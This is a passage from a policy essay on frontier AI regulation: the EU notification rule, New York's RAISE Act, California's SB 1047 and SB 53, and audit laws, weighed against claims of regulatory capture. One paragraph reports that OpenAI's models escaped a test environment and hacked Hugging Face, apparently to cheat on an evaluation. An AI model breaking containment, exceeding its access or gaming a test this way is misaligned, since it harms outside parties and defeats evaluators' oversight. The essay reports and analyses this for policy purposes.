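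Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finalised the rule. The duty had been inexpensive to comply with, but because it rested on an executive order rather than a statute, a new president could easily abolish it.

### Notification in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or once they know that it will. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", so the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later.

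A developer must notify the Commission but can release its model without waiting for an answer. It can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold. It must publish a list of the models with systemic risk, but the supporting information stays with officials.

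### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

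The final text, which Hochul signed in March 2026, closely follows California's SB 53. It has no ban on release, and the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. The rewrite also changed the test for who counts as a large developer, which had been $100 million spent on computing. The test is now annual revenue above $500 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. A start-up could have met the old test by spending investors' money before it had made any sales.

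Tech:NYC (2025), which represents technology companies in the city, welcomed the alignment with California. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the Act while asking for a federal law. A political fund backed by Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced it would oppose the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the Assembly. The changes to the text fit corrosive capture better than a plan to exclude rivals, because they made the law less demanding and exempted more small companies. They don't prove either kind of capture, since Hochul had a reason of her own and a uniform rule across states has advantages.

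The rewrite did add the register. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. The developer files it with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. According to the text of the law on Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, the statement must give:

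- the developer's names, its principal address and its offices in New York;
- for a private company, everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or did in the previous five years;
- for a publicly traded company, anyone who owns 50 percent or more;
- three people whom officials can contact.

New York's list covers the company's ownership and contact details but nothing about its models. Hadfield and colleagues wanted information on each model's size, training data and capabilities. DIGIT can require further information in the form, and the Act has other requirements that cover models. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a model, a summary of its risk assessments. They must also send DIGIT a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

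The department divides the cost of running the scheme among the large developers in "pro rata shares" rather than charging a fixed filing fee. The statute does not define what the shares are proportional to. New York pays for its supervision of banks and insurers similarly. A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the facts change or the model changes ownership. DIGIT can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file. A full year of fines would total $365,000, less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company in scope.

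The filings are partly public. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, but the Act bars it from including their contact details. The text on the New York State Senate website exempts incident reports and the summaries on internal use from the state's freedom of information law, but not disclosure statements. A journalist could presumably request one, subject to the general exceptions for trade secrets.

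DIGIT opened its filing portal on 10 November 2026 (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). It had announced its first full-time hire only that September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). On 17 November the attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). A state spokesperson would not say how New York would act against a company that failed to register (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*).

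### Where each law draws its line

A law of this kind needs a perimeter, a test that separates the developers it covers from everyone else. Legislators have mostly used training compute, sometimes combined with revenue. A developer can estimate compute in advance by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, needs about

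6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.25 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP

| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Main filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 FLOP | No test | Notification to the Commission |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | No register |
| New York's RAISE Act | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million for registration and the heavier duties | Disclosure statement to DIGIT |

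Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, has requirements similar to California's and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers.

Suppose a company with $50 million in annual revenue trains the model in this example. If it offers the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission, because 3 × 10^25 operations is three times the EU's threshold, which applies regardless of revenue. It has no duties under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because the model used less than a third of the computing needed to trigger either law and the company earns only a tenth of the revenue. Illinois's law should not apply to the company either, since it is aimed at the same large developers.

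If the company's next model uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and its revenue stays the same, the company becomes a "frontier developer" in California and New York, but not a large one. It must publish a basic report on the model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. It still does not have to register in New York. The RAISE Act's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so the Act sets no fine if the smaller company breaches its duties.

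### Cheaper computing and a fixed threshold

A rough calculation shows how quickly cheaper computing could bring more developers over a fixed threshold. Suppose one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same run will cost $35 million after four years and less than $9 million after eight. By then, a well-funded university could cross the threshold, which Biden's officials had set above almost every model in existence at the time.

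The number of models above the lower European threshold of 10^25 FLOP has already grown quickly. Training GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and in early 2023 hardly any other model came close. By June 2025 the research institute Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25. The register that Hadfield and colleagues proposed would have grown at a similar rate unless someone raised its threshold.

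Raising the threshold protects small developers, but it can also exempt models that are still dangerous. A model does not become safer when computing gets cheaper, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. An earlier version of the RAISE Act explicitly covered distilled models, but the final text does not mention them.

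### Covering companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that statutes cover large AI developers rather than particular models or uses. Dean Ball, a policy writer, worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. A test based on a feature of the company, such as its spending on AI research, does not become outdated whenever someone finds a more efficient way to train models. Regulating the company also suits risks that come from its conduct, such as poor security or careless use of its models before release, which are hard to attach to any single model.

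The obvious weakness of Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is that a small company might build a dangerous model. The approach is safest while only large companies can afford frontier training, and the falling cost of computing undermines that condition too.

New York's test is partly based on the company, because revenue decides who must register. It counts affiliates, so a large corporation cannot avoid registering by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary. But revenue doesn't measure capability. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling a product. A company like that could train an extremely capable model and still not have to register. Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea would cover it if the law counted spending instead of revenue.

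### Registration as a barrier to entry

Registration is close to negligible as a barrier to entry. The company in the example would not file anything in New York. Reports as detailed as those in the 2024 draft rule would cost it $67,000, which is less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $42 million it would spend on computing for its model at the prices assumed above.

The shared cost of DIGIT could matter more to a company that has just crossed the revenue threshold. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers paid equal shares, each would owe $2 million, which is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01 percent for one earning $20 billion. Shares proportional to revenue would remove the difference. Even equal shares would be unlikely to stop a rival that already earns half a billion dollars, and DIGIT has no power to turn an applicant away, so the rule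 would be of very little use to a company that wanted to use regulation against competitors.

The safety benefit is also modest. New York will know who owns each large developer and whom to call in an emergency, which is useful and costs little. It should learn more from the incident reports, but the definition of an incident is narrow. The clause on theft, for example, would require a report of a frontier model's stolen parameters only if the theft led to death or injury. New York has also set up a centre at Binghamton University to test advanced models, but the centre can study only what the companies disclose publicly, as Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* pointed out.

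People who fear that registration is a first step towards licensing can cite Hadfield and colleagues, who advocate registration and described it that way. In New York, Hochul has said she wants to build on the Act and is considering a requirement for "kill switches" to shut down a model that is out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). DIGIT can add reporting and publication duties by regulation, but the Act gives it no power to approve or refuse a model, so licensing would need another vote in the legislature. The register would make licensing easier to set up, because the state would already have an office, a list of companies and some staff who understood the subject. It would also give legislators better evidence about whether licensing was needed.

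## Two California bills: SB 1047 and SB 53

SB 53, the law that New York followed, was California's second attempt to regulate frontier models. The first, SB 1047, would have required far more of developers. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Largely the same companies lobbied on both bills, so comparing the two shows how their positions changed as the duties got lighter.

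### SB 1047's thresholds and duties

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million worth of computing. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have reset the FLOP figures every year, while the dollar figures would have risen only with inflation.

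Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a written plan, called a safety and security protocol, for testing the model and managing its risks. The developer had to test for "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

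Despite that ban, SB 1047 did not create a licence, because no official had to approve a model. The developer judged the risk itself and had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by a senior executive, within 30 days after release. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, with redactions for trade secrets and public safety. It had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

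The shutdown requirement, which opponents called a "kill switch", applied in the final text only to models that the developer directly controlled (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Meta, for example, would not have had to disable copies of its open-weight models that others had downloaded.

Under SB 1047, the attorney general could sue for up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for later ones. These fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Courts could also award damages, and could order a developer to comply before any harm had occurred. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could compare its safety plan with those of companies with similarly powerful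 models, so the leading developers would have helped set the standard for any company that caught up with them.

SB 1047 included some precautions against capture. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the agency's rules, and only one seat was reserved for the AI industry and one for the open-source community. No member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

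The start-up described earlier, with $50 million in annual revenue, would spend about $167 million on computing to train its model with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP at $2 an hour per chip. SB 1047 would have applied in full, with a maximum fine of about $17 million for a first violation and $50 million for a later one. If the price of computing had then halved, the same run would have cost about $83 million and the bill would not have covered it. Cheaper computing lets more developers cross a fixed FLOP threshold, and the cost test would have offset that effect.

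### The companies' letters

Andreessen Horowitz (2024), Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, argued against the bill in a letter to Wiener on 2 August. The firm had invested in nearly 100 AI companies, and it argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect them, since several had already raised more than that to pay for training. It said large companies had "armies of lawyers", whereas a start-up would need expensive outside counsel. It also complained that auditors had no agreed standards, and that anyone who modified an open-weight model might come under the law.

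Some of these points were sound. A well-funded start-up at the frontier would have faced the same duties as Google, whatever its revenue. But the bill counted only the cost of computing for a single model, not the money a start-up raised. Andreessen Horowitz also cited three models from Google, Meta and OpenAI that exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP as evidence that the law would soon apply more widely. That threshold applied to fine-tuning. The companies had trained all three models from scratch, so the relevant threshold was 10^26 FLOP, and outside estimates put all three below it.

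The letter also predates amendments that an Assembly committee made in mid-August. Andreessen Horowitz had objected to certifications under penalty of perjury, a new Frontier Model Division with wide discretion, and rules on fine-tuning that applied regardless of how much the fine-tuning cost. The final text contained none of these. It also addressed the firm's concern about public records requests by exempting safety plans and audit reports from them.

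Investors in start-ups and a trade group funded by large technology companies both claimed that the bill would help incumbents. The trade group, Chamber of Progress (2024), had warned in April that it would "entrench the largest incumbent players". If the group's funders had believed this, they would have had a commercial reason to support the bill.

Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024) quotes Google's prediction that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and reports that more than 130 start-up founders and Y Combinator, which invests in early-stage start-ups, signed a letter against the bill. Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and of unrealistic obligations on open-source providers, according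 to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. The open-source obligations were a particular worry for Meta because the bill would have made it consider what people might do with modified copies of its models, over which it had no control.

OpenAI opposed the bill on 21 August, in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's focus on safety but wanted Congress to make the rules. It argued that biological and nuclear risks belonged with federal agencies that had the necessary expertise, that state agencies would compete with them for scarce specialists, and that companies and engineers might leave California. It said states could deal with issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

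Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports. This was nearly right, since OpenAI mentioned the safety protocols and the new board only to argue that a state should not be in charge of them. Its position was partly consistent with Altman's Senate testimony, in which he had asked for a federal agency. But Congress was not about to create one, so in practice OpenAI was choosing between this bill and no binding safety duties of comparable strength.

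In July, Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. The company wanted the state to deter harm by holding developers responsible afterwards, rather than by prescribing safety measures and punishing companies before any harm had occurred. On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the amended bill. Anthropic (2024) described it as about halfway between the original bill and what the company had suggested. The company now believed that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain.

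Amodei liked the requirement to have a safety plan and be honest about it, because some companies had no plan and nothing stopped the others from misleading the public about theirs. He still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm, the short deadline for reporting incidents, the scope of the whistleblower protections and the requirement that cloud companies check their customers. He expected the burden on companies like Anthropic to be manageable and noted that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. He did not formally endorse the bill in the letter.

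Elon Musk, who had founded the AI developer xAI the year before, wrote on X on 26 August that California should probably pass the bill. It would have applied to OpenAI, which Musk was suing, and to xAI if xAI kept increasing the size of its models. Imbue, a smaller developer that expected it might one day train a covered model, also supported the bill, according to *Support for SB 1047*, a page the bill's backers published.

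### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) objected to SB 1047 for reasons that had little to do with start-ups. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where a model was used and whether it handled sensitive data or made critical decisions, so a large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic functions.

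To meet the first objection, legislators would have had to cover smaller models, which is what the investors most feared. The second objection is close to IBM's argument to the Senate in 2023 for regulating uses of AI. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and he did not rule out a law that applied only in California. But he wanted any such law to rest on evidence about what AI systems could do. He also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, so the state had an economic interest in the outcome.

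### What the opposition says about motive

The large developers' response to SB 1047 is considerable evidence against the theory that, as a group, they wanted heavy rules in order to exclude competitors. The bill would have created a barrier to entry by imposing audits, legal liability and a detailed safety plan on any company that tried to join them at the frontier. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it, and Anthropic asked for a weaker version. OpenAI and Google could also have used the bill against Meta, because it would have burdened Meta's open-weight releases more than their own closed models.

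OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 does not refute the theory of regulatory capture, because the bill would have done little to keep start-ups out. It would have exempted nearly all of them, and the companies already at the frontier would have paid most of the cost. But a company that wanted protection from start-ups would have asked for a lower threshold, so that the bill covered more of them, and OpenAI's letter did not.

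Critics can reply that developers want regulation only if they have shaped it. Anthropic's conduct fits this, since the company became more favourable to the bill after the legislature adopted many of its amendments. But the amendments reduced the state's power over every covered developer, including any newcomer, and did not raise rivals' costs relative to Anthropic's. If they were an attempt at capture, it was corrosive capture, which weakens regulation. Anthropic's explanation, that safety methods were changing too fast for detailed rules, was also plausible in 2024.

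OpenAI's position is harder for the critics to explain, because it opposed the amended bill even though, by its own account, it had talked with Wiener's staff for several months. The critics could answer that OpenAI preferred Washington because it had more influence there. It had signed voluntary commitments with the White House in 2023, and federal promises it had helped to write would have been easier to accept than lawsuits by California's attorney general. But if critics take a company's support for a rule as proof that it shaped the rule, and also take opposition as proof that it wanted a rule it could shape, no position can count in the company's favour. A better test is whether the changes a company requests would ease the requirements for everyone or increase the burden on its rivals.

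### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of academics and other experts to advise on frontier models, and Wiener drew on their work for SB 53. Three advocacy groups officially sponsored the bill: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to a California Legislature floor analysis. The state Senate approved an early version by 37 votes to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) and the final version by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

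SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), replaces most of SB 1047's duties to act safely with duties to disclose. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The same developers have the reporting duties that New York later copied, and California's Office of Emergency Services receives the summaries on internal use.

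| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million of computing for one model | Over 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Required before training | Published framework, large developers only |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; developers say how they use outside assessors |
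| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | No duty |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation, large developers only |

Legislators also dropped the Board of Frontier Models, the checks on cloud customers and the liability provisions. They kept whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster for academics and start-ups. California addressed audits again in 2026, in separate laws.

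Under SB 1047, the $50 million start-up in the example would have needed an annual audit and a full safety plan, and it could have faced a fine of $17 million. Under SB 53, it only has to publish a short report and disclose critical incidents, and the law's fines do not apply to it. The maximum fine for a large developer under SB 53 is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in that group and much less for the others.

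### The cost of doing what one already does

Senator Scott Wiener's office presented SB 53 as a way to turn the developers' voluntary commitments into law and create a level playing field. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, three days after the Assembly last amended it. Anthropic (2025) acknowledged that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

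A law of this kind costs a company only the difference between what it requires and what the company already spends. Suppose the required work costs $20 million a year. A developer that already spends $18 million on it pays another $2 million, while a rival of the same size that spends $5 million pays another $15 million. Codifying the practice of the most careful companies therefore raises their rivals' costs, in Salop and Scheffman's sense. SB 53, though, imposes its full duties only on rivals with revenue of more than $500 million. It also removes any advantage they gained by spending less on safety, and that is a legitimate purpose for a safety rule.

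Anthropic argued that without SB 53, competition might tempt developers to cut back on testing and disclosure. The law makes that harder. It requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids them to mislead the public about catastrophic risk. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation for reporting serious dangers, and it gives the state information about internal use that the public does not see.

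The law's main weakness is that each developer writes its own framework. A company can comply with a weak plan, or weaken a strong one, as long as it explains itself. In his letter on SB 1047, Amodei had warned that transparency needed harder incentives behind it, such as liability, because companies might otherwise adopt very weak practices and face only public disapproval. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without those incentives, though it asked for more detail about tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules.

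Anthropic was the only major AI company to back SB 53 publicly, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. OpenAI lobbied against the bill and said it could "live with" it only after it passed. This weakens the reply that developers want the rules they have shaped. They had shaped the substance of SB 53 by writing the frameworks it was based on, but most of them still preferred not to have the law.

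### The dispute of October 2025

Two weeks after Newsom signed the law, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding on X to a post by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

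According to The Decoder, Clark called the attack perplexing. He said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had supported a state law only because Congress had not acted. He thought that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, and that AI products should carry something like the labels on food and medicine. He also feared that without modest rules now, governments would overreact later, as he thought they had with nuclear power. This last argument is open to the same suspicion as Olney's 1892 advice to the railways, though a label with real information would be worth more to the public than nominal supervision.

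Amodei replied a week after Sacks's post. He pointed to SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and said it made no sense for Anthropic to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers. The exemption is the stronger argument. The start-ups that buy Anthropic's models are mostly not the ones that would train competing models, and a company can value its customers while wanting to be rid of its competitors.

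SB 53's text gives Sacks's claim about start-ups very little support. Most AI start-ups build products on models that other companies have trained, and the law places no requirements on them. It also appears to exempt a start-up that fine-tunes another company's frontier model, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 FLOP. A start-up that trains such a model would spend about $140 million or more on computing, at $2 an hour per chip. The report it must publish covers matters like the model's release date, languages and intended uses. If this took $100,000 of staff time, it would add less than 0.1 percent to the computing cost. The law also could not have done any direct damage by October 2025, because it did not take effect until the following January.

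However, Sacks was complaining about state regulation in general, where his case is stronger. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems covered far smaller businesses than SB 53 does, and a start-up selling across the country may have to hire lawyers to find out which state laws apply to it. But this falls far short of showing that Anthropic is "principally responsible". Wiener had been trying to regulate frontier models since before Anthropic took a position on SB 1047, and the company endorsed SB 53 only days before the final vote.

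Sacks's charge lacked evidence of either intent or harm to the public interest, both of which Carpenter and Moss require. If Anthropic did hope to gain an advantage, the companies with the most to lose were other large developers with weaker safety programmes, not start-ups. Sacks worked for an administration that wanted to stop states from regulating AI, and his profession profits when start-ups do. Anthropic and its critics have since funded rival political campaigns.

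### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom that large firms could absorb the costs of state rules while "early-stage teams often cannot". A year later it asked California for more such rules. On 15 July 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised the laws in California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), but warned of "policy creep" if states added to their common core. He also thought that states should leave major national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts.

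On 21 August, OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to require more than disclosure. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in the Fortune article *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI wanted the law to make developers monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems or reading confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

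The situation had changed in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, apparently to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. The attack exposed a gap in SB 53. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack met the second condition. A duty to watch for break-ins during development would directly target this kind of attack.

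Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, an AI control systems company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the proposal could create a "moat" around established developers. Smaller ones would need more staff, technology and internal committees, which slow development. Kimura's own business might gain from a monitoring requirement, so the criticism does not obviously serve his interests. He also accepted that the safeguards might be necessary even if they had this effect.

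OpenAI's description of its new safeguards makes the suspicion reasonable. OpenAI said they had taken substantial engineering work and a meaningful amount of computing, and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It would therefore benefit if its competitors had to do the same. But it would also have this interest if the safeguards were essential, because a company that slows down to be careful loses ground to competitors that don't.

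If legislators applied the duty only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, it would bind Google, Meta and Anthropic but not start-ups. Kimura's moat would appear if the duty later spread to smaller developers. Even then, some of the cost would rise with the size of the training run. Monitoring that used 3 percent of the computing would cost $5 million for a $167 million run and $30 million for a $1 billion run. The cost of engineers and committees is closer to fixed, so it would take a larger share of a smaller company's budget.

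OpenAI made its request ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year. That left legislators little time to turn it into legislative text with a threshold and penalties, which the company would then have had to support or oppose.

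## The audit laws of 2026 and the market they create

An early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outsider every year to check whether they followed their own safety plans. Legislators removed that requirement and cut similar ones from bills on chatbots and on AI in health care, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). In 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers, and California passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which deal with the auditors. The same year, a Republican and a Democrat in Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set some national rules for both audits and auditors.

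An audit law requires AI developers to buy audits from other companies. Developers may shape the requirement to suit themselves, and auditors may be lenient with customers whose business they depend on.

### Regulators that companies choose

The design behind some of these texts predates Anthropic. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, was working at OpenAI in December 2019 when he and Gillian Hadfield, who later co-wrote the registry proposal, posted the first version of their paper. In the journal version, *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), they argue that governments cannot write technical rules fast enough for AI. They also object to leaving the rules to industry bodies, because many of the choices involve values, and voters cannot hold those bodies to account.

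Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, and licenses private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors compliance and penalises violations, while the government audits the regulator. Competition among regulators is supposed to produce better and cheaper methods.

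Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. A government can catch this if it can measure the outcome. Fraud happens every day, so a lax regulator of banks would soon have a bad record. Catastrophes are too rare to expose a lax regulator this way. Suppose a developer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing one each year under a strict regulator, and a 1 percent chance under a lax one. After five years, the strict regulator has a 99.5 percent chance of a clean record and the lax one a 95 percent chance. The government would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise it wanted them to provide.

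Dean Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers could opt in to oversight by a private body that the government had authorised. Those that met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for injury or loss) over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that later sponsored SB 813.

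Ball has also claimed that technology firms have seldom lobbied for regulatory barriers against their competitors. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which supports his claim. But OpenAI and Anthropic backed the audit laws in Illinois and California. Whether their support counts against his claim depends on how much of a barrier those laws create for competitors.

### What the three schemes require

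American legislators call the licensed private bodies independent verification organizations, or IVOs.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is audited | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Volunteers only | Two tiers of large developers |
| Standard | The Act's rules on safety frameworks | Criteria still to come | The developer's own framework; for the top tier, also whether its safeguards are adequate |
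| Who approves the auditor | Nobody | Government Operations Agency | Commerce Department, for IVOs only |
| Who hires the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| After a bad result | Possible fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | No automatic penalty | Possible fines of up to $1 million a day; suspension if catastrophe is imminent |

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026. Its audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements for a safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The auditor's report must describe any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest.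 The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to a guide by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

The attorney general can use a bad report to seek fines, but the report does not trigger a penalty by itself. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) puts the maximum fine at $3 million, even for repeat violations. The larger weakness, as with SB 53, is that a company can pass the audit by following a weak plan it wrote itself. The audit still has some value, because outsiders no longer have to take the company's word that it does what it promised.

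California's laws do not require frontier developers to undergo audits. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating independent verification organizations (IVOs) and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses "reasonable market rates", but the payment cannot depend on the result, according to the bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

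Under AB 1405, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California from 1 January 2029 without registering with the same agency. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check on controls that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 53 doesn't require one, so demand will depend on other laws. The official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators softened the rule against auditors joining the companies they audit. An earlier version barred auditors from accepting a job with those companies for 12 months after the audit. The final digest mentions a bar only while the auditor is taking part in the audit.

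Anthropic endorsed the two California bills in August, and OpenAI endorsed them in the hours before Newsom signed them on 9 September, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. The legislature had already passed the bills by then. They require nothing of either company, so the endorsements are weak evidence of the companies' motives. Both companies also publicly supported SB 315, which does bind them. That is better evidence that they will accept outside checks, though still modest given the size of the fines.

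### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the federal bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it reserves the audits for the bigger ones. The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures size over the previous 36 months and counts affiliates:

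- a large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development;
- a very large one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

A large developer must pay for a yearly audit of its compliance with its own framework, much as in Illinois, though federal regulations would set minimum requirements for the framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other.

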